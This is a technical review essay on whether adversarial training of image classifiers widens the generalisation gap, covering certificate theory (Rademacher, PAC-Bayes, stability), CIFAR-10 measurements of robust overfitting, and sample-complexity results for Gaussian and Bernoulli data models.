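# Generalisation certificates for adversarially trained models: does robust training widen the generalisation gap?

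## What adversarial training changes and what a certificate promises

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model more resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs by including such altered inputs in its training. Researchers developed it because a neural network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a change too slight for a person to notice. Adversarially trained models withstand attack much better than ordinary ones. On image benchmarks, though, they do far better on their training data than on new data, and this gap is wider than it is for ordinarily trained networks.

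A generalisation certificate is a proved upper limit on a model's expected loss on new data, computable from the training data and some stated constants. Many of the limits derived for adversarially trained models rise with the strength of the attack or the size of the model's weights. This rise may explain why these models have a wide generalisation gap, or it may only reflect the method of proof, and we need careful definitions to tell which.

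### The two objectives

Ordinary training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ (a list of d numbers, such as the pixels of an image) with a label yᵢ. The model has weights θ. A loss ℓ(θ, (x, y)) measures how wrong its prediction for x is when the right answer is y, and training looks for the weights with the smallest average loss:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ, yᵢ))

Adversarial training places an imagined attacker inside the sum. The attacker sees the weights and may move each input to any point x̃ᵢ within a distance ε, choosing the point where the loss is largest:

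minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ, (x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)) : ‖x̃ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε }

Here ε is the perturbation radius, and ‖·‖ is the norm the designer has chosen to measure distance. The ℓ∞ norm, common for images, limits the change to any single pixel, while the ℓ₂ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The standard loss is the loss at the unchanged input, and the adversarial loss is the maximum inside the sum.

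*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this min-max problem central to the subject, though problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximisation is the task of attacking a given model, and the outer minimisation is the task of training a model that withstands attack. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves back into the allowed region if the step has left it. A measured adversarial loss is therefore a lower bound on the true one, since a better attack could only raise it.

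A model with a single weight shows the difference between the objectives. The model predicts y by θx, the loss is the squared error, and the two training examples are x = 1 and x = 2, both with label 3. Ordinary training gives θ = 1.8, which predicts 1.8 and 3.6 and has an average loss of 0.9. Suppose an attacker can then shift each input by up to ε = 0.5. The prediction of 1.8 is too low, so the attacker lowers that input to 0.5. The prediction of 3.6 is too high, so the attacker raises that input to 2.5. The average loss rises to 3.33. Adversarial training minimises the average loss under the worst such shifts, which gives θ = 1.5. This reduces the adversarial loss to 2.81 but raises the standard loss from 0.9 to 1.13.

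### Four gaps and a cost

The generalisation gap of a model is its expected loss on new data, R(θ), minus its average loss on the training data, r(θ). (Some papers, including *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015), subtract the other way round.) Two kinds of training and two kinds of loss give four gaps. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) organises its certificates by the same four combinations.

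To compute all four in the one-weight example, we need to know where new data come from. Suppose the inputs 1 and 2 are equally likely and the label is 2x plus 1 or 2x minus 1, with equal chance. Two labels of 3 are then a perfectly ordinary draw, and the results are these:

| Training | Loss | Average on training data | Expected on new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (θ = 1.8) | Standard | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
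| Ordinary (θ = 1.8) | Adversarial | 3.33 | 3.71 | 0.38 |
| Adversarial (θ = 1.5) | Standard | 1.13 | 1.63 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial (θ = 1.5) | Adversarial | 2.81 | 3.69 | 0.88 |

The standard gap is measured with the standard loss and the robust gap with the adversarial loss. People who say that adversarial training generalises badly are usually comparing the top and bottom rows, 0.20 against 0.88, which differ in both the weights and the loss used to measure the gap. The middle rows help to separate the two effects. Here the change in weights alone raises the standard gap from 0.20 to 0.50, and switching to the adversarial loss brings the gap to 0.88. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, use the middle pair for the same purpose with real networks.

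This toy example doesn't show that adversarial training widens gaps in general, or even within the toy problem. If the two labels had been 1 and 5, which was equally likely, adversarial training would have picked θ = 2 and both of its gaps would have been exactly zero, while ordinary training would have picked θ = 2.2 and had a standard gap of 0.20. The gap depends on both the model and the sample it was trained on, so a general claim has to average over samples or hold for nearly all of them. A small gap is also not good in itself, since a classifier that an attacker can fool on every training and test image has a robust gap of zero.

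The robustness cost is the test error of the adversarially trained model on unchanged inputs minus that of the ordinarily trained one. In the table, measured in loss, it is 1.63 − 1.10 = 0.53. Both terms refer to new data, so the robustness cost is not a train-test gap, although it often goes by a similar name. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) uses "gap" in its title for the robustness cost, which it defines in the text as the "cross generalization gap". *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) has a similar usage. The two quantities can change in opposite directions as the sample grows. In one of the models that Chen and colleagues analyse, when the attacker is strong enough, the robustness cost grows with every added training example towards a positive limit, whereas the train-test gap in the same model goes to zero.

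### What a certificate covers

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the typical form of a numerical certificate: with probability at least 0.99, the expected loss of the trained model is at most 0.12. The probability, 1 − β in general, is over the random draw of the training set. If many teams each collected n examples from the same source, trained by the same recipe and computed their own bound, at most a fraction β of them would get a false one. The 0.99 is not the chance that the next prediction is right, and the certificate does not cover data from a different source.

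Such a statement is easy to prove for a model that someone fixed before seeing the data. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, gives

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √( ln(1/β) / (2n) )

with probability at least 1 − β. For n = 10,000 and β = 0.01 the added term is 0.015. A trained model does not qualify, because training selected it for its low loss on these very examples. If training chooses among M candidates, one can demand that the inequality hold for all of them together, and ln(1/β) becomes ln(M/β). A million candidates raise the added term only to 0.030. But a network's weights can take infinitely many values, so the count M has to give way to something else, and the theories below differ in what they put in its place.

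One way around the problem is to keep some data out of training, test the finished model on them and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the test result, since the model was fixed before it was tested on those examples. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) points out that this gives valid guarantees, but the model can't train on the 10 to 35 per cent of the data that practitioners usually set aside. This method is simple and often gives a tighter bound than a certificate computed from training data. However, a training-data certificate allows every example to be used for training and, perhaps more relevant here, its formula shows which quantities it depends on. Some certificates are vacuous. For example, a bound of 140 per cent on an error rate adds no information, because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

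A robustness certificate, unlike a generalisation certificate, concerns a single input. It guarantees that no change within radius ε will alter the model's prediction there. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) calls the corresponding measure pointwise robustness, which is the smallest radius at which that guarantee fails. A prediction can be robust in this sense and still be wrong, and a proof for one input guarantees nothing about another. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) makes the same distinction, noting that work on provable defences computes upper bounds on the adversarial loss and reduces them on the training data, usually with no guarantee for new data.

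### Three routes to a certificate

One replacement for the count M is a measure of how flexible the whole class of candidate models is. Toss a coin for each training example, write σᵢ = +1 or −1 for the result, and look for the model whose losses line up best with the tosses. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the average success of this search:

(1/n) · E_σ [ max over the class of Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(θ, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) ]

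The complexity is zero for a class with one member, whose losses cannot adapt to the coins, and one half for a class that can produce any pattern of losses of 0 and 1. For losses between 0 and 1, every model in the class satisfies, with probability at least 1 − β, R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + 2 × complexity + 3√(ln(2/β)/(2n)). A complexity of one half therefore makes the certificate vacuous, because the bound is then at least 1. As Yin and colleagues observe, the theorem also holds for adversarial training, with the adversarial loss replacing ℓ everywhere. The difficulty is in calculating the complexity when the formula contains a maximum over perturbations. In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) judged the bounds then available too loose, and in many settings vacuous.

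PAC-Bayes theory works with a probability distribution over models. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a prior π, which spreads probability over the possible weights. Training then produces another distribution, the posterior ρ, and the certificate applies to the average loss of models drawn from ρ. The price of learning is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(ρ‖π) = E_ρ[ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ))], which is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as ρ concentrates where π put little probability. For losses between 0 and 1 and any λ > 0 chosen in advance, a bound due to the statistician Olivier Catoni, which Alquier proves in a page, holds for all posteriors at once with probability at least 1 − β:

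E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + λ/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/β) ) / λ

Picard-Weibel and colleagues give an example with two predictors and n = 500. One predictor makes no errors on the data, the other has a loss of one half, and the prior gives them equal weight. With λ = 100 in the formula above, the posterior puts nearly all its weight on the first predictor, the KL divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the certificate for β = 0.05 is 0.062. For adversarial training, the adversarial loss again replaces the standard loss. The certificate here uses the fact that the loss lies between 0 and 1, but squared error has no upper limit, so certificates for regression have to use the moments of the loss instead.

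Algorithmic stability concerns the training procedure rather than the class of models. In the definition that Hardt and colleagues use, a procedure is γ-uniformly stable if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss at any point by at most γ, where the expectation is over the procedure's random choices. The expected gap is then at most γ, because a training example differs from a fresh one only in that the procedure has used it. If the two are swapped and the model is retrained, the expected loss on that example changes by at most γ, and averaging over all n examples gives the bound. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to the adversarial loss. A bound on the expected gap holds only on average over training sets, whereas a certificate must hold for nearly all of them. High-probability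 bounds date from 2002 but had an extra factor of √n, which *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) reduced to logarithmic factors.

### Why a larger bound does not show a larger gap

In the two-predictor example, if only the prior changes and now gives the perfect predictor one chance in a million, the posterior still puts nearly all its weight on that predictor. But the KL divergence becomes 13.8, and the certificate triples from 0.062 to 0.19. The data, training loss and true gap are the same as before, so the increase is unrelated to how well the model generalises.

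The same doubt applies to a certificate that grows with ε, because the gap itself may be growing, or only the slack between the gap and its limit. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore warn that their upper bounds for the different cases are not directly comparable. A certificate also usually limits the expected loss rather than the gap, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the one-weight example, the labels 3 and 3 gave an expected adversarial loss of 3.69 and a gap of 0.88, while the labels 1 and 5 would have given a higher loss, 4, and no gap.

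To prove that one generalisation gap is larger than another, one must either calculate both exactly, as in the table above, or show that a lower bound on the larger exceeds an upper bound on the smaller. Without a proof, one can measure the gaps on held-out data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a comparison, but of sample sizes rather than gaps. In a simple data model, robust learning can need many more examples than standard learning, whatever the training algorithm or model family.

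Yin and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers the adversarial Rademacher complexity is never below the standard one. They acknowledge that this lower bound applies to complexity and not to generalisation, and add that complexity closely tracks the largest generalisation gap in the class. That is true, but training does not necessarily produce the classifier with the largest gap. For deep networks, the upper bounds are far larger than the gaps themselves. Xiao and colleagues (2026) report bounds above 10⁹ for image classifiers, although no error rate can exceed 1. They still use the formulas as rough proportional guides to the four gaps. That may well be a sensible heuristic, but the evidence that the gaps differ comes from their measurements.

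## Image classifiers on CIFAR-10: the measured gaps

Researchers have measured these gaps most often on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual attacker may change every colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit, written as ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, applies to every CIFAR-10 result below unless stated otherwise. Most of the results are error rates rather than losses. The robust error is the share of images that a model gets wrong under attack, and the standard error is the share it gets wrong on unchanged images.

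### A network that fits every attacked training image

Mądry and colleagues trained a residual network, a common type of image classifier, with layers ten times wider than usual. After ordinary training, it correctly classified 95.2% of the unchanged test images. After adversarial training against an attack of seven gradient steps, it correctly classified 87.3% of the unchanged test images and 45.8% of those altered by a 20-step attack.

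The following year, Schmidt and colleagues plotted robust training error next to robust test error. Their network classified the whole training set correctly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of the attacked test images correctly, which was then the best published figure. Its robust gap was therefore about 50 points. It classified about 87% of unchanged test images correctly, so most of its test errors appear only under attack.

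The same kind of training gave a small gap on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Robust test accuracy was around 90%, and robust training accuracy was close to that. MNIST is an easy case because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding them removes much of the attack. But the result still shows that adversarial training doesn't produce a wide gap on every dataset.

All these figures depend on the attack used to measure them. The network that scored 45.8% against the 20-step attack scored 50.0% against seven steps and 56.1% against one. Measuring training error with the seven-step attack and test error with the 20-step attack would therefore inflate the gap by a few points. Even when both errors are measured with the same attack, a better attack might raise them by different amounts. So although a measured robust error is a lower bound on the true robust error, the measured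 gap could be larger or smaller than the true gap.

### Robust overfitting

The 50-point gap was measured at the end of training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked robust error during training. They trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, at 0.1 and cut it tenfold after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling.

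Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting. It surprised people because ordinary deep networks rarely overfit in this way, and practitioners usually train them for as long as they can. Standard test error didn't reveal the problem either, since it fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

The pattern also appeared on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), on CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10, with 100 classes) and on the much larger ImageNet:

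| Dataset | Radius (ℓ∞) | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet result is the noisiest, with a standard deviation of nearly nine points over the last five epochs. On CIFAR-10, the rise was smaller with an ℓ₂ attacker, from 28.4% to 31.1%.

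Robust test error on CIFAR-10 began to rise right after the first cut in the learning rate, so the cut seemed a likely cause. Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules: many small cuts spread over 500 epochs, a linear decline, a cosine-shaped decline, and a rise followed by a fall. The test error curves became smoother, but all of them still turned upwards, and none reached as low an error as the sudden cut did. On SVHN, where training started at the lower rate of 0.01, robust test error began to rise before any cut. The sudden cut is therefore probably not the cause, although a low learning rate may be needed for the error to rise.

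Stopping training early was the most effective remedy. To avoid using test images to choose the stopping point, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on those. With a smaller residual network, ResNet-18, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best version at any point in training. Early stopping narrows the generalisation gap because it lowers robust test error and also leaves robust training error higher. In networks of every width they tried, the version with the lowest robust test error had a higher robust training error than the final version.

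This also changed how people read earlier progress. Plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the 43.4% robust error reported for TRADES, a method that balances standard accuracy against robustness. That figure had looked like a large advance on plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

The paper then tests the standard remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18, each at its best setting but without early stopping. All of them gave a higher final robust error than the 46.9% from early stopping. Penalising the absolute size of the weights (ℓ₁ regularisation) gave 53.0%. For penalising their squares (ℓ₂ regularisation), the paper reports 55.2% in the main text but 51.4% in an appendix. Cutout, which blanks out a square patch of each training image, gave 48.8%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and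 their labels, gave 49.1%.

The heaviest weight penalties removed the gap between the training and test curves entirely, but they constrained the network so much that its robust test error was worse, so selecting among these models by the gap alone would have led to the wrong choice.

Doubling the width of the wide residual network reduced overfitting, measured as the difference between best and final robust error, but did not eliminate it. The best error fell from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%, so the difference shrank from 8.2 points to 7.0.

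### Four gaps in one network

Xiao and colleagues measured all four combinations of training and loss for VGG-19, an older image classifier, to separate the effect of the new weights from that of the harsher loss. They trained it for 200 epochs with the same two learning-rate cuts, using a 20-step attack in training and a 40-step attack in testing.

| Training | Images | Training error | Test error | Gap |
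|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unchanged | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | Unchanged | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

The gap in the second row is zero because the attacker fooled the ordinarily trained network on every training image and every test image. Once an attack has pushed both error rates to 100%, their difference doesn't measure generalisation. An attacker with a radius of zero can't change the images, so the gap starts at the 10.45 points in the first row. By 8/255 it has vanished because the network has got worse on the training images rather than better on the test images.

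Adversarial training can itself go wrong in this way when researchers save time by training against a single gradient step. The network may learn to resist only that step, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a wide residual network trained by the simplest single-step method classified 84.89% of unchanged test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from robust overfitting, which is visible only on data that the network has not trained on. A stronger attack on the training images immediately reveals catastrophic overfitting.

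The gap grows by 48.45 points from the first row of the table to the last. If we change the weights first and keep the images unchanged, the gap grows by 15.89 points, and attacking the images then adds 32.56. In this order, the new weights account for about a third of the increase. But if we attack the images first, the gap drops to zero, and changing the weights then adds 58.90 points. The first order seems more sensible because the network can do its task at every step, but the one-third share still depends on the order chosen.

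The third row is the clearest evidence that adversarial training widens a gap. Both networks are tested on the same unmodified images and both fit the training set perfectly, yet the adversarially trained one has a standard gap two and a half times as large. Xiao and colleagues connect this with its larger weights. Because neither network makes training errors, the standard gap equals the standard test error, so the 15.89 points are also the standard accuracy lost through adversarial training.

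Some of VGG-19's 58.90-point robust gap must come from the length of training. Robust overfitting added 8.2 points to the wide residual network's test error, and if VGG-19 behaves at all similarly, early stopping would have noticeably reduced the gap, though it would hardly have removed it.

### What changes with the radius

The table covers a single radius. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0 to 20/255, and they split the test loss into two parts. The idea is to imagine training the same kind of network on many different training sets. Write f(x) for the class probabilities that one such network gives to image x, f̄(x) for the average over all the training sets, and y for the correct answer, with probability 1 on the right class. With squared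 loss,

E‖y − f(x)‖² = ‖y − f̄(x)‖² + E‖f(x) − f̄(x)‖²

The first term on the right is the bias, the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance, which measures how much predictions change from one training set to another. Considering only the probability given to the right class, suppose half of the training sets lead to 0.9 and the other half to 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Their sum, 0.13, is the average squared error. Yu and colleagues had only one CIFAR-10 training set, so they split it into halves, trained a network on each half and estimated the variance from the disagreement between the two networks.

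On unchanged test images, the bias rose steadily with the training radius and made up most of the loss. The variance rose and then fell, peaking near the radius at which the network could only just fit the attacked training images. Yu and colleagues defined that radius as the smallest with a robust training error above 2%. They found the same shape on CIFAR-100, on a ten-class part of ImageNet, and with ℓ₂ attackers. The peak's position depends on the network as well as the radius. When they held the radius at 8/255 and varied the network's width, the variance rose until the network was just wide enough to fit the training set and then levelled off.

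The variance has to fall eventually as the attacker gets stronger. Training against an attacker too strong to resist pushes a network towards giving every class the same probability, whatever the image. A network that did this would have no variance, because changing the training set wouldn't affect its predictions, and all its error would be bias. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case in which small networks predicted one class for every image.

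Below the 2% point, the robust training error is almost zero, so the robust gap is almost equal to the robust test error. Above it, the training error rises too, so the test error can keep rising while the gap stays the same or shrinks. Anyone claiming that the gap grows with ε therefore needs to specify whether they mean below or above this point.

The steady rise in bias seems odd because, in the textbook account, a model flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly has low bias and high variance. Here the bias dominates even where the training error is zero. Yu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a strong hidden form of regularisation. More data may still help, because the bias was calculated for networks trained on 25,000 images, and networks trained on more images may well have less of it.

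Yu and colleagues also used the hump in the variance to test a popular explanation of the gap. Papers on adversarial training often draw the training examples as points on a plane, each surrounded by a small box showing where the attacker can move it. The boundary between the classes has to wind around the boxes, and it becomes more jagged as they grow. A different sample would give quite a different boundary, so under this explanation the variance should keep rising. It did in a simulation with 20 points on a plane, but with 20 dimensions instead of two the hump appeared. Photographs also show the hump, so the two-dimensional picture is misleading for them.

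The hump in variance also appeared when Yu and colleagues replaced the attack with random noise, provided that they drew fresh noise throughout training. When they added the noise to the images once, before training, the variance only rose. The hump also appeared without a neural network, in logistic regression, a linear classifier, on simulated data with 100 dimensions.

These results are for unchanged test images, so they concern the standard gap. When Yu and colleagues also attacked the test images strongly enough, both bias and variance fell as the training radius grew, presumably because a network trained against larger changes is more robust to them. We therefore can't assume that the steady rise in bias also applies to the robust gap.

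*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports robust test errors for a single-step method designed to avoid catastrophic overfitting. With matching training and test radii, the error was 23.86% at 2/255, 37.88% at 4/255 and 57.57% at 8/255. Part of that rise comes from the stronger attack at test time. These figures are test errors, not gaps, but each is an upper limit on the corresponding gap because training error can't be negative.

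### More data and larger networks

Extra data improved robust accuracy more than any of the regularisation methods that Rice and colleagues tried. They used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 additional photographs and trained the ResNet-18 on these together with CIFAR-10. Its lowest robust test error fell from 46.7% to 40.2%, and the error no longer rose so steadily late in training. It instead fluctuated over a range of nearly ten points and averaged 47.1% in the last epochs, so choosing when to stop still mattered. Yu and colleagues found that extra data reduced both bias and variance, while starting from an adversarially pre-trained network mainly reduced bias.

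According to Xiao and colleagues, the best methods in 2020 and 2021 reached a robust accuracy of about 80% on training images and 60% on test images. The gap had shrunk by about 30 points, from about 50 to 20, but only about 13 of those points came from higher test accuracy. The rest came from lower accuracy on the training set.

Later work replaced extra photographs with synthetic ones from image generators. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained hundreds of networks to measure how robust accuracy depends on network size, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic images. Their largest network, trained on 500 million samples, correctly classified 93.68% of unchanged test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. AutoAttack is harsher than the attacks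 behind the older figures, so the rise from 47% to 73.71% understates the improvement, if anything.

Size alone did not cause this. With the same computing budget as the previous record-holder, a network with 79 million parameters and more training images reached 71.59%. The previous record-holder had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69%.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the Bartoldson network first on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from the leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%, and treats the highest as the state of the art, although the Bartoldson network's record was already three points higher.

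RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy on test images, which limits the size of the robust generalisation gap but doesn't determine it. The top model classifies 73.71% of attacked test images correctly, so its robust test error is 26.29% and its gap can't be larger than that. This limit is about half the 2018 gap. The gap is smaller if the model also makes mistakes on attacked training images, as the models of 2020 and 2021 did.

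Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that predicts a ceiling near 90% robust accuracy, however large the network and the dataset. To find out why, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. They judged 727 of these invalid, meaning that the attack had changed the picture so much that its label no longer fitted. Without those images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The exact share of invalid images is uncertain because only three people, all from the research team, rated them, but such images lower the robust accuracy that anyone should expect at this radius.

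Preliminary results suggest that attacks on training images also produce invalid images, whose labels no longer match what they show. If so, a network that fits every attacked training image must have memorised some of these mismatched labels, which would explain part of the 50-point gap measured in 2018.

Synthetic data also changes what a train-test gap means. In the runs behind the formula, the networks saw nearly every synthetic image only once. The loss on an image just before the network trains on it is therefore effectively a test loss, and there is almost no gap for new images from the same generator. The record network trained on one real photograph for every seven synthetic images. If the 500 million samples include both kinds, it saw each real photograph about 1,250 times and could have memorised it. A generalisation certificate computed from the synthetic images would cover new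 images from the same generator, but not the 10,000 real photographs in the test set.

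## Known data distributions: how many more samples robustness needs

When data come from a simple artificial distribution, researchers can often calculate the test error exactly, and some of the resulting theorems hold for every possible training method. Nobody can calculate how large a network's generalisation gap should be on CIFAR-10, because the distribution its photographs come from is unknown.

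### Two Gaussian clouds

Schmidt and colleagues study data from two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one per label. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yθ* plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each of its d coordinates. The vector θ* is unknown and has length √d, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get w = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and predicts the sign of w·x.

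If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single training example gives a standard error of at most 1% with high probability. The noise on any one coordinate can be much larger than the signal, but it largely averages out across the d coordinates.

Now suppose an attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε. The best attack pushes each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score of the correct class by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The weights consist partly of signal and partly of noise left over from training, and both contribute to this drop.

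Take d = 10,000, every entry of θ* equal to +1 or −1, σ² = 43 and ε = 0.25. On average, each coordinate adds 1 to the score of the correct class, and the attacker takes away 0.25 times the average size of a weight. A typical training set gives these results:

| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Attacker's effect per coordinate | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 1.32 | 1.1% | 77% |
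| 2 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.1% | 43% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.68 | below 0.1% | 8% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.53 | below 0.1% | 0.4% |

A learner who knew θ* would have almost no robust error, so a robust classifier exists and the only difficulty is finding it from so few examples.

The number of examples needed for robustness, seven in this case, grows with the dimension. If σ² stays at 0.43√d, one example is still enough for a standard error of about 1%, but a robust error of 1% takes 29 examples when d is a million and about 210 when d is 100 million. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for any ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. Below that range, one example is enough for robustness too.

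### Why no other method does much better

To prove the lower bound, Schmidt and colleagues draw each coordinate of θ* from a standard normal distribution. Given the n training examples, a new example with label +1 follows a Gaussian distribution centred on some vector z, and one with label −1 follows an identical distribution centred on −z. The attacker subtracts z from every positive example and adds z to every negative one. Both distributions are then centred on zero, so no classifier can tell them apart, and the expected error is one half.

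This attack is allowed only if no coordinate of z is larger than ε in absolute value. The coordinates have standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 ln d) times that. The attack therefore works when n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d). With σ² proportional to √d, this limit is a constant times ε²√d/ln d, which matches the upper bound except for the logarithm.

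The attack doesn't depend on the classifier and uses only one perturbation per class. The bound therefore also applies to a harmless-looking shift in the data between training and testing.

At moderate dimensions the lower bound is weak. In the example with d = 10,000, it does not even rule out learning from a single sample. When d is 100 million, it shows that every method has an expected robust error of at least 47% with seven samples, but simple averaging needs about 210. The bound also averages over random θ*, so a method with some prior knowledge of θ* could do better than the bound. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be easier because they are less noisy and have structure that a network's design can exploit.

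These theorems concern sample size, but they also have implications for the generalisation gap when the model fits its training set. In the first row of the table, the classifier gets its one training example right even under attack, so its standard gap is about 1 point and its robust gap is 77 points. That classifier was not trained adversarially, so the whole difference comes from the harsher loss. The lower bound does cover adversarial training. Any method that fits its attacked training examples but has too few of them must have an expected robust gap of nearly 50 points or more.

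### Data with only two values per coordinate

The result changes if the coordinates can only be +1 or −1. In the Bernoulli model of Schmidt and colleagues, θ* is a pattern of +1s and −1s, and each coordinate of x matches the corresponding coordinate of yθ* with probability ½ + τ. One example is again enough for a low standard error if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). With d = 10,000, a τ of about 0.076 gives an error of 1%, although each coordinate matches less than 58% of the time.

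Linear classifiers again need about √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to become robust when ε is of the same order as τ. If ε exceeds 3τ (0.23 here), no linear classifier has a small robust error, however much data it gets. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, and it needs only one training example to reach low standard and robust error.

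So the extra √d applies only to linear classifiers here, but to every classifier in the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea by adding a fixed thresholding layer to a network for MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white. The network needed far fewer examples to become robust, and at ε = 0.1 this change alone brought it close to the best published robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where colour values are spread over the whole range.

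They also trained networks on different-sized subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching it on unchanged images. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show standard accuracy levelling off well before robust accuracy does.

### When more data raises the robustness cost

Chen and colleagues ask whether more data removes the extra loss that robust training causes on unchanged inputs. They call this extra loss, averaged over training sets, the "cross generalization gap". They also use Gaussian clouds, but with the linear loss −y(w·x) and a cap W on the size of each weight. This loss keeps falling as the score of the correct class rises, so it differs from an error rate.

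One coordinate with W = 1 shows the mechanism. The input x is yμ plus noise, and u is the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. Ordinary training sets the weight w to +1 or −1 to match the sign of u. Adversarial training maximises wu − ε|w|, which gives the same weight if |u| is above ε and zero if it is below. It therefore ignores any feature that the attacker could cancel in the training average.

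The published proof gets this last step wrong. It flips the sign of the weight when |u| is below ε, although a weight of zero gives a lower adversarial loss. Correcting the mistake halves the robustness costs in the theorem but doesn't change when they rise and fall. With the correction, μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 0.9 give:

| Training examples | Robustness cost | Train-test gap, ordinary training | Train-test gap, adversarial training |
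|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.31 | below 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 400 | 0.16 | below 0.01 | 0.02 |

The ordinary model's advantage over the adversarially trained model grows until there are about 24 examples and then shrinks. With very little data, the ordinary model often gets the sign wrong, so its advantage is small. With more data, it nearly always gets the sign right, while the adversarially trained model still sets its weight to zero about 40% of the time because μ is only slightly larger than ε. The advantage disappears only when u almost always exceeds 0.9.

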